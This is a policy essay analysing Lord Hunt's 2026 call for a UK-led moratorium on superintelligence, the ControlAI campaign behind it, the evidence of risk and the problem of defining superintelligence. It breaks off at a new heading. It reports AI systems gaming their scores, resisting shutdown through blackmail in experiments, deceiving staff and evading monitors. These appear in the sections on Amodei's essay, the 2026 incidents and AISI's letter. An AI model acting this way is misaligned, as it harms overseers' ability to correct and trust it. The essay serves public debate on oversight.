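# Lord Hunt's call for a UK-led moratorium on superintelligence

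## What Lord Hunt proposed, and the campaign behind it

In February 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour member of the House of Lords, called on the United Kingdom to lead an international pause in the development of superintelligent AI. His opinion article, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, appeared in Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, during the week of the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February. Britain had started this series of meetings at Bletchley Park in November 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. Seoul and Paris hosted the next two, and by New Delhi both the name and much of the agenda had moved towards investment and the uses of AI. Lord Hunt objected to this shift, writing that calls for a ban must not go unheard while governments "desperately compete to secure investment" from the AI companies.

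Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all mental tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Companies train these models on very large numbers of specialised chips. "Compute" is the computing capacity this takes, often measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). It matters to anyone who wants to halt AI development because chips and data centres are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. A moratorium is a halt meant to last until stated conditions are met. A prohibition is a legal ban, with or without conditions for lifting it.

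### Who Lord Hunt is

According to UK Parliament's *Lord Hunt of Kings Heath*, Philip Hunt was director of the National Association of Health Authorities from 1984 to 1996 and then chief executive of the NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations. He entered the Lords in 1997.

He then served as a minister under three prime ministers, and UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* lists the dates. He was a health minister under Tony Blair until he resigned in March 2003 over the invasion of Iraq. He came back in 2005 as a work and pensions minister and returned to health in 2007. Gordon Brown moved him to justice and later to environment, energy and climate change, and made him deputy leader of the Lords. Keir Starmer appointed him an energy minister in July 2024, and he left that post in May 2025. None of these jobs was in technology, defence or foreign affairs. He writes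 as an experienced legislator who finds the experts' warnings credible and claims no technical authority of his own.

By the time of the article, he was a backbencher in the unelected House of Lords, which limited what he could do about his proposal. Members can question ministers, open short debates, propose amendments and introduce bills, but a bill that begins in the Lords still needs the Commons to pass it. The Lords can delay most legislation by about a year but cannot stop a determined House of Commons. Ministers negotiate treaties, but a peer can make them state a position in public. Lord Hunt did this on 29 January 2026, when he asked in a short debate what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

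### The argument

The article opens by citing warnings about advanced AI. Lord Hunt quotes at some length Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had written shortly before that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that nobody could be sure its institutions were mature enough to use it. Amodei is a shrewd choice because he runs one of the companies that a moratorium would stop. The other warnings come from government or from work that governments sponsor. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, has spoken of a future risk from autonomous systems that evade human oversight. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, warned in December 2025 of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". The International AI Safety Report, an assessment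 by a large panel of experts, describes similar scenarios. Loss of control here means that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it.

Lord Hunt reports these warnings fairly. The official ones all concern what might happen, or in AISI's case what might happen in the worst case, and none is a forecast. His argument therefore also needs the unstated premise that a possibility this grave justifies a halt even when nobody can say how likely it is.

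Lord Hunt argued that each AI company feels "compelled to speed ahead because their competitors are doing the same". As evidence, he cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries would follow. Lord Hunt saw no sign that the companies could or would arrange this among themselves, and concluded that governments had to act. If every developer would accept a pause provided the others did too, this is a collective action problem, and solving it requires someone who can bind them all at once.

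States also compete, and Lord Hunt concedes that the major military powers have "a clear incentive" to use superintelligence for a decisive advantage. He replies that AI is already part of many military systems, so a country that led the race could lose control of its own forces. "No nation has an interest in this outcome," he writes. That is true, but it supports his case less than he suggests. A government may agree that losing control would be a disaster and still press on, because it trusts its own engineers or because it fears a rival's victory more than an accident. The main powers' shared interest in avoiding the disaster gives them a shared interest in stopping only if they roughly agree on how likely it is, and Lord Hunt does not try to show that they do.

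He argues more convincingly against those who think agreement is out of reach. He accepts that this is a bad time for diplomacy and that the international order may be breaking down. But he points to the 1980s, when the Cold War adversaries agreed on "a landmark nuclear de-escalation treaty" (he must mean the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987), and to the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s, which he says 98 per cent of nations have ratified. These examples show that rivals can sign arms agreements when relations are poor. He does not discuss whether AI is similar enough to missiles or nerve gas for the precedents to apply.

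Lord Hunt argues that Britain's record makes it "uniquely positioned" to lead. The country regulated in vitro fertilisation in the 1990s, before the technology had fully developed. It began the AI summits and set up AISI. Its diplomats helped to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Ottawa Treaty on landmines and the Arms Trade Treaty. This record supports the more modest claim that Britain knows how to convene states and draft rules, but it includes no evidence of leverage over the United States or China, whose companies build most of the models in question.

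Finally, he addresses ministers who worry about the economy. He argues that Britain need not impose "sweeping regulations" because it can aim its rules at the most powerful models and leave useful applications alone.

The article is well under a thousand words, too short for the detail of a draft treaty, and anyone who wanted to act on the proposal would have to fill several gaps. Lord Hunt does not define superintelligence or give any measure of compute or capability that would let an official recognise when a developer was close to it. He names no inspectors or penalties, and he does not say which countries would have to join before a moratorium took effect.

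### The Statement on Superintelligence

The "clarion call" in Lord Hunt's opening sentence is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from the previous autumn. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. It had already organised the best-known earlier appeal of this kind, a letter in early 2023 calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research.

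The new letter's operative text is a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and "strong public buy-in". A context note above it defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and says that many leading companies aim to build it within the next decade. The note also lists what the organisers fear, from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction. People can therefore sign for different reasons, without believing that extinction is likely.

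The letter went public on 22 October 2025, when Bloomberg Government published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its organisers had chosen the mix of names carefully. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own release, lists two pioneers of modern AI first, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, followed by the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. Five of the signatories were Nobel laureates. Fortune (2025) also lists Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

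The number of signatures rose quickly. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* reported more than 800 public figures at launch, and by that evening the Future of Life Institute reported over 15,000 signatures in total. The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, soon reported more than 50,000. One copy of the Statement's page shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute's website listed 134,015 for the letter.

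Most signatories are members of the public who filled in a form. The institute checks email addresses and filters out duplicates, so the total is a reasonable measure of the campaign's reach, but not of expert opinion. The signatures of Bengio and Hinton are stronger evidence of that than another hundred thousand names, though even they do not establish the "broad scientific consensus" that the letter sets as a condition. The letter is evidence that eminent researchers want the burden of proof to fall on the developers. Lord Hunt uses it as such, and adds that policymakers in New Delhi "should take note".

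### Three demands in one article

What exactly does Lord Hunt want governments to do? His wording shifts as the article goes on.

Lord Hunt twice refers to a prohibition on superintelligence "for the foreseeable future". Taken literally, this is a ban with no stated conditions for lifting it. When he discusses diplomacy, he asks about the prospects for "a moratorium on the development of ASI". By then he has summarised the Statement as a demand that work stop until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it, so this halt could be lifted. But when he draws his conclusion from the experts' warnings, he writes that governments must "build safeguards into ASI development" to make sure that it goes ahead only safely and under control, which would allow development to continue under supervision.

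Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, reconciled the three for the Statement when it appeared. In remarks that The Decoder quoted, he denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On this view, a developer may build superintelligence once it can show that the system is safe. If nobody knows how to show that, the requirement stops the work, as a ban would, until somebody finds out.

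The three regimes would differ once a company announced that it knew how to build superintelligence safely. Under a safeguards regime, a regulator would examine the evidence and might issue a permit, perhaps to that company alone. A moratorium on the Statement's terms would remain until scientists in general were persuaded and the public had agreed, and the second condition has nothing to do with engineering. Under a prohibition for the foreseeable future, the company would have to ask legislators to change the law. The article does not make clear which of these regimes a minister should propose. Given its title and his question in the Lords, Lord Hunt probably wants a moratorium on roughly the Statement's terms and uses the other phrases loosely.

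The headline, the line beneath it and the body of the article also differ on what would be halted. The headline refers to "research", but Lord Hunt writes throughout of "development", as the Statement does. A moratorium on research could reach university mathematicians and the people who study how to keep advanced systems under control, whose results would be needed before anyone could lift it. The line beneath the headline refers to a pause on "the world's most advanced AI models", which describes frontier models that already exist and that millions of people use. Editors commonly write headlines and the lines beneath them, so the body of the article, where the target is superintelligence, is the better guide to Lord Hunt's view.

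### ControlAI and its list of supporters

The phrase "for the foreseeable future" is not in the Statement, but it does appear in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a LabourList article published in December 2025 by another Labour supporter of the same campaign. The article also describes Britain as "uniquely well placed" to lead and bases that claim on AISI, as Lord Hunt does. It is more concrete than his proposal, calling for a law that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator. The shared phrasing suggests that Lord Hunt was putting a common case in his own voice. This is normal among people who work with one campaign, and it doesn't affect whether their argument is sound.

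The campaign belongs to ControlAI, a non-profit whose founder and chief executive is Andrea Miotti. Lord Hunt names the group twice in the article as part of the coalition for a prohibition. In the January debate he had thanked it for "the support it is giving me". The biographical note under the article covers his career but doesn't mention this support.

ControlAI holds on its main public page, *Superintelligent AI*, that superintelligence built anywhere could cause human extinction, that no method exists to control it, and that states must therefore prevent anyone from creating it. Its staff define superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The Statement's organisers define it by performance on mental tasks, so a system might meet one definition without meeting the other. Miotti was still pressing for a ban in September 2026, when he urged governments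 not to wait for another warning shot in a Time article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

There is little public information about ControlAI's funding. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site and therefore a weak source, ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, a London AI company, and was trying to raise £1 million around the turn of 2026, with no major funder disclosed. The same entry classes it as a 501(c)(4), an American tax category for non-profits that lobby.

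ControlAI briefs legislators one at a time. It started with British legislators in November 2024, and by its own count has since briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, as well as the British prime minister's office. After a briefing, it invites them to sign its short *Campaign Statement*, which Lord Hunt has signed. Signatories agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but the statement does not call for a ban or a moratorium.

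The list passed 100 names in the week of 11 December 2025, California Insider reported, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. At about that time ControlAI said it had briefed over 150 British parliamentarians, so roughly two in three had signed. That is a very high proportion for a lobbying group, and the mildness of the text must have helped. By early May 2026 ControlAI counted 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The list, which had grown fast in 2025, then nearly levelled off. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) gave the figure as "more than 125" at the end of July, and the figure on ControlAI's website was still "over 125" in August.

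The campaign's supporters want different things. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer and now one of its leading voices, told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. These goals are compatible, but someone who worries that Britain is falling behind in AI development may not support the halt Lord Hunt wants.

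A better measure of support for a ban came in September 2026. On the 8th, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the Commons to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

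The letter's 70 signatories were all members of the Westminster Parliament, so the fair comparison is with the 93 rather than the 125. Several people, including Butler and the Labour MP John McDonnell, are on both lists. Many of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster were evidently ready to move from binding regulation to prohibition once there was a bill to support. Even so, 70 is a small fraction of the two Houses' combined membership of well over a thousand.

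## Judging whether the danger justifies a halt

Lord Hunt drew his warnings from four sources: an essay by Dario Amodei, a lecture by the head of MI5, a report by AISI and the International AI Safety Report. None of them recommends a halt, and Lord Hunt does not claim that they do. Their warnings can still be sound, but the conclusion that the danger justifies a moratorium is his own. Whether he is right depends on the evidence behind the warnings and on what has happened in the ten months since he wrote.

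### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei's essay came out on 26 January 2026, three days before Lord Hunt's debate in the Lords. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it "more for his remedies than his warnings". Lord Hunt used it more for its warnings.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks what a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared around 2027. The "country" is millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thinks such AI could be one or two years away, or much further. The adviser's worries would include terrorists using the systems to kill on a huge scale, a government or company using them to seize power, and economic and social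 upheaval. The systems might also act on aims of their own, the danger the moratorium campaign stresses most.

Amodei's evidence that AI might do so comes largely from experiments at Anthropic. In one, researchers gave the company's model, Claude, training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude then deceived and undermined the employees who gave it instructions. In another, they told Claude it would be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other developers often did the same. In a third, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then behaved destructively in other ways. The researchers fixed this by changing the instruction to allow cheating.

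Critics object that such experiments entrap the model by building a situation in which bad behaviour is the logical response. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments. This is fair, but it supports only the claim that training can go wrong in ways its designers don't expect. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park told the Lords about the blackmail experiment in a debate recorded in Hansard (2026). He called it a glimpse of "what losing control looks like" and did not mention that the engineer was fictional.

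Amodei hedges heavily, writing near the start, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." He denies that dangerous behaviour is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds, and thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. He wants laws that make companies disclose their safety practices and the problems they find, with stricter rules later if the evidence justifies them. He also wants to keep advanced chips from authoritarian states.

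Amodei calls a halt "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to enforce a halt on them. This objection is about whether a halt would work, so Lord Hunt could accept everything Amodei writes about the danger and still disagree. Amodei also sees "a decent chance" that much stronger action will one day be justified, but says that it would take "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". By the end of November he had outlined a plan for a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

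### The line about "all life on earth"

One of Lord Hunt's quotations from the essay is misleading. He writes that powerful AI might go as far as "destroying all life on earth", but Amodei used these words about an organism.

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and the enzymes that break down biological material each fit only one hand. In 2024 a group of scientists warned against making "mirror life", organisms built from molecules of the opposite hand. Existing organisms might be unable to digest mirror life, so it could multiply unchecked and crowd everything else out. Amodei fears that an AI far more capable than today's could work out how to make such an organism and help somebody do it, though he notes "substantial scientific uncertainty" about both the making of mirror life and its effects. He raises this danger in a part of his essay that begins by assuming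 people have solved the problem of control and AI does what they tell it.

The essay supports Lord Hunt's earlier speech, given in January, but not the article. According to Westminster Brief, he told the Lords that individuals might develop biological weapons able to kill millions or, in the worst case, destroy all life. This combines two passages of the essay, which attributes the millions of deaths to more ordinary biological agents, but it identifies the source of the danger correctly.

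A perfectly obedient system could bring about the disaster Amodei had in mind, and the defences he proposes include filters on what models will answer and checks on orders for synthetic genes. But the article goes straight on to MI5's and AISI's concerns about systems that evade control, so a reader will assume that he was describing what an uncontrolled superintelligence might do. Lord Hunt could instead have cited the part of the essay where Amodei discusses AI systems that might exterminate humanity. He could also have made a more useful point for his case by mentioning that Amodei, who doubts most forms of international cooperation on AI, thinks biological weapons may be an exception because even dictatorships do not want bioterrorism.

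### The official warnings

Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, gave his annual lecture on 16 October 2025. According to the introduction to *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), it was mainly about terrorism and hostile states. Lord Hunt cites its passage on AI, about "potential future risks" from autonomous systems, which the House of Lords Library quotes. McCallum said he was choosing his words carefully because of "the risk of hype and scaremongering". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and was an optimist about technology overall. He raised the matter because AI capabilities continue to "power ahead", and he thought bodies such as MI5 and AISI should be thinking about it. The Independent reported that he also said ignoring the potential for harm would be "reckless".

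McCallum's remarks justify preparation, which is all he asked for. Lord Hunt keeps the word "potential" when he cites them. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer who also had ControlAI's help, was less careful. The question he put down for debate in January included the words "potential future risks", but Hansard shows that in his speech he quoted McCallum as warning simply of "risks".

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 has a firmer basis. It brings together two years of tests on frontier models, and its stated purpose is to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding of what those models can do. Some of the tests covered skills that a system would need to act outside human control, including simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, which means a system copying itself onto other computers. Success on the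 self-replication tasks rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to thomaster's personal blog, *Don't say I didn't warn you*.

That is a striking rise, but the tasks were simplified, and they tested whether models can copy themselves when asked, not whether they would try to unasked. AISI warned of irreversible loss of control only as a worst case, and ministers have been just as guarded. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the junior technology minister said that many experts take the possibility seriously, but did not say how likely the government thought it was (Narayan, 2026).

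The scenarios Hunt cites from the International AI Safety Report are useful to anyone drawing up safeguards, but a scenario does not include an estimate of how likely it is. The report summarises the science for governments and leaves the choice of policy to them.

### How fast capabilities are rising

The best evidence of urgency comes from measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Researchers estimate how long a skilled person would need for each of a set of tasks, then find the longest tasks a model completes at a given success rate. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, this length has been doubling about every five months. thomaster puts the doubling time at 4.7 months and notes that this is shorter than earlier estimates. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year.

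AI has improved even faster at software engineering. The same blog cites the Government Office for Science, which found that the length of tasks models could complete about half the time rose from four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every three months.

AISI warns that its tests cover only part of what a real attack requires, and the Government Office for Science warns that a result on one kind of task does not prove general autonomy. Neither trend is certain to continue. But if treaty negotiations took three years and AISI's trend held, the systems in use at the end could complete cyber tasks about 200 times as long as those that systems could complete at the start.

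In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers were now appearing during development, before a model's release. The institute proposed to help the industry write better technical standards and said it was not trying to impose requirements.

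### The incidents of 2026

When Lord Hunt wrote, most of the evidence of AI systems defying their developers came from experiments. In July 2026 it happened outside the laboratory. About 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated over five days to manipulate their own scores, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some 700 of them then carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the work. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that summarises AISI's later account.

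The reported harm was the intrusion itself. The incident matters because so many agents broke the rules together for days without their developer noticing. Nobody staged it, so it also weakens the argument that the earlier experiments were artificial. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents were trying to get a better score, which is a familiar fault in AI training, and the victim detected them. The account does not suggest that they resisted once people knew about them.

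On 16 September a coalition of American campaigners, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They argued that that summer's incidents, together with whistleblowers' accounts, should make it clear that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents do show that companies can fail to supervise their own agents. The case for existential risk also assumes that future systems will have the same faults and far greater abilities, and that supervision will not have improved by then. Those assumptions may prove correct, but a break-in at one company cannot establish them. The coalition asked for binding standards and independent audits, and did not ask for a halt.

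### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter, which his office published the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is the most serious official assessment since Lord Hunt's article and is more specific than anything he could cite.

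Their subject was AI that builds AI, and the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, explains how this works. More capable AI can do more research, and the research produces more capable AI. When the loop needs no human involvement, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. People still set the priorities and judge the results, but their share of the work is shrinking. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. At OpenAI, each researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year, ai-monitor reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that this use of AI has roughly doubled the speed at which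 models improve.

Supervision has not kept up. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Its automated monitor flagged around 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, and people read about 50 of those. One remedy is to have AI check AI. AISI tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which missed 19 per cent of another model's known violations. When AISI also gave it the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51 per cent, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations look justified.

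The tests are becoming less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra recognised in 85 per cent of runs that it might be in a test, although AISI had tried to disguise the tests. Amodei reported in January that when Anthropic's researchers altered a model internally so that it mistook a test for a real situation, it behaved worse. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

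De Zoete and Burnikell, whom Faisal quotes, concluded that there is no known way to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They also found "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They told Burnham that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

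The directors hedge that sentence twice, since they are highly uncertain even that this *could* happen. Their primer adds that there are reasons why progress might slow down as well as speed up. Still, the letter strengthens Lord Hunt's case. In February he had to rely on an undated worst case. By November the government's own testers were describing a process already under way, giving figures for its speed, and saying that they lacked the means to make it safe. Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement to keep humans in control, rather than a halt (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

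### The sceptics' case

Some people doubt that present methods can lead to superintelligence. According to Hansard, Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, told the Lords in January that there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI. She cited experts who believe that systems built on language models will never reach that level unless they gain some form of physical body. If they are right, a moratorium would ban something that nobody is close to building.

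This view has become harder to hold during 2026. Software without a body now leads a quarter of the research at one of the main AI companies. Some human abilities may require a body, but recursive self-improvement depends on research skill, which AI is gaining without one.

Other sceptics accept that AI will become very capable but deny that it will turn against people. They argue that developers train models to do what people ask, and that nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner becoming a murderer because there is nowhere for such an impulse to come from. Amodei believes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, holds this position. The July incident counts against it, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company without any murderous impulse while pursuing a better score.

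The sceptics have a much better argument against the claim that disaster is the expected result, and Amodei himself makes it. Pessimists reason that developers train AI to achieve many different goals, and that because gaining power helps with nearly all of them, the system learns to seek power in general. Once it is capable enough, it seeks power over people. Amodei objects that this treats "a vague conceptual argument" as if it were a proof. Pessimists assume that a model pursues one goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters and motives from the text they learn from. He has also seen many neat predictions about AI behaviour fail. He still accepts the weaker claim that training is unpredictable, that some of the odd behaviour it produces will be persistent and destructive, and that in a very capable system this could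 be disastrous. The evidence from 2026 fits this weaker claim well.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, accepted the danger but attributed it to a different cause. She told the same debate that AI would escape control because people had designed systems "in which no one is responsible", not because it had suddenly become clever. The fact that only 50 of 100,000 transcripts were read illustrates her point well. If she is right, the remedy is to make companies supervise what they run, which a government could require without imposing a halt.

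### Estimates of extinction

Campaigners often quantify the danger. Lord Fairfax told the Lords that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had assessed the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Amodei gave that range in a 2023 interview, but he was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, which includes outcomes short of extinction, and he counted misuse by people as well as failures of control.

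Peers have also quoted a 2022 survey of researchers, and figures of between 5 and 20 per cent. AI Impacts, an American research group, ran the survey by writing to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. About 17 per cent replied, or 738 people. Their median answer was a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. AI Impacts asked a smaller group a narrower question, about the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 10 per cent. In late 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers from more conferences, and the median for an extremely bad outcome was again 5 per cent.

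Critics have good reason to treat these figures with caution. A narrow outcome can't be more likely than a broad one that includes it, so the gap between 5 and 10 per cent suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording. The people who replied may differ from the large majority who did not, and people who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects on society. The questions also set no date, which makes them a poor guide to the next few years, and both surveys came before the systems and incidents of 2026. The surveys do show that serious concern is common among people in the field, and that most of them think extinction is unlikely.

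A more recent estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who in September 2026 put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10 per cent. Gaydio reported that he added that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening "faster than we thought". City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* quotes him as saying that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", alignment being the work of making AI act as its developers intend. This statement deserves more weight than his percentage, which is one person's judgement, because he is in a position to know whether Anthropic has a plan.

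### From misbehaving agents to a case for stopping

Alex Sobel, the MP behind the ASI Bill, makes a far stronger claim than any of these sources. He argued in PoliticsHome that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "nobody will control it once it exists", and that it will resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. The evidence shows only that agents sometimes break rules in pursuit of a goal, that their abilities are rising quickly, and that developers often fail to notice what the agents do. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and people could still stop the systems they have observed. Sobel's prediction could be correct, but he states as fact something that AISI's directors call highly uncertain.

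A case for a halt does not need that much certainty, but it does need an estimate of how far a halt would reduce the risk and what people would lose by it, as well as an estimate of the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, that a worldwide halt would remove all of it, and that a British initiative has a one in ten chance of bringing about such a halt. The initiative would then cut the risk by one percentage point. That is an enormous reduction by the ordinary standards of public safety, even if each of the assumptions is several times too generous. A government would have to weigh it against the medical and economic benefits that people would lose or wait longer for, and against the possibility, raised by Amodei, that a partial halt would let less careful developers take the lead. If that possibility is likely enough, the halt could increase the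 danger.

Amodei's own standard was stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger. AISI's letter partly meets it, but also raises a problem with waiting for more. The evidence has to come from tests and monitoring, which are both becoming less reliable as models learn to recognise tests and the volume of work outgrows the people who check it. A government that waits for proof may therefore find it harder to get. This is a better argument for stopping early than any percentage estimate of the risk, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that extinction is likely. But it doesn't quite fit Lord Hunt's proposal, which would halt the development of systems above a certain level of ability. The danger AISI describes comes from handing AI research over to AI, which the companies have already begun to do.

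## Defining what would be stopped

Lord Hunt assures ministers that Britain can aim "targeted regulation" at "the most powerful models posing the greatest risks". To do this, officials would need to know how powerful is too powerful and how to measure it. His article offers no test, and the word "superintelligence" is too loosely used to provide one. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in September 2026 rebranding AI in general as "Super Intelligence" across the federal agencies. Under that usage, a treaty against superintelligence would cover any chatbot that a government office uses.

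People have tried to define what a moratorium would stop by comparing AI with people, describing the damage it could do, listing the steps that lead to superintelligence, or choosing a quantity to measure. Suppose that in late 2026 a company has an internal model that solves open mathematical problems and does much of the company's AI research, but still fails some questions about pictures that most people find easy. Whether a moratorium would stop this model depends on the definition. The example is close to what has already happened. An internal model at OpenAI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry, and by August AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research.

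### Comparison with people

The Statement on Superintelligence defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" mental tasks. The organisers' press release, by Hardin, requires only that the system beat all humans at "most cognitive tasks". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". These definitions mean the same thing in conversation, but a court would treat them differently. "Most" could mean 51 per cent of tasks, and nobody has a list of tasks to count.

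The laboratory model probably falls outside the Statement's wording. It beats nearly everyone at mathematics, but a child can beat it at reading a picture, so it does not outperform all humans at essentially everything. A prosecutor might argue that "essentially" allows for a few odd failures. The model might well count under the press release's wording, depending on how it does at everything else. Neither text gives a way to decide, and a developer could stay outside the Statement's wording by leaving a weakness unfixed.

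Google DeepMind's researchers have a more careful scheme with five levels. In the *Superintelligent AI Debate* of January 2026, Lord Tarassenko recommended it to the Lords as the best definition available. A system at level 1, "emerging", is about equal to an unskilled person. Levels 2 to 4 match the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a system at level 5, "superhuman", outperforms everyone. The scheme also separates narrow systems, built for one kind of task, from general ones. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is already at level 5, but only as a narrow system. Lord Tarassenko put general AI at level 1.

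This separation is useful to Lord Hunt, who wants beneficial applications to flourish. A ban on general systems at level 5 would not affect AlphaFold or its successors, however superhuman they became. A government could also use the levels to act in stages. Lord Tarassenko wanted ministers to consult on regulating general AI as it moved from level 1 to level 2, a step he thought was much closer than level 5.

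The scheme works less well for a general system whose abilities are very uneven. The laboratory model is at or near level 5 in mathematics, but below level 1 on the pictures it fails. An average would hide both facts. Somebody has to decide which tasks count and how much weight each one gets, and that decision, more than the definition, would determine whether the model was legal. Any reasonable weighting would put the model above level 1, but its failures would keep it below level 5.

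### Danger to the state

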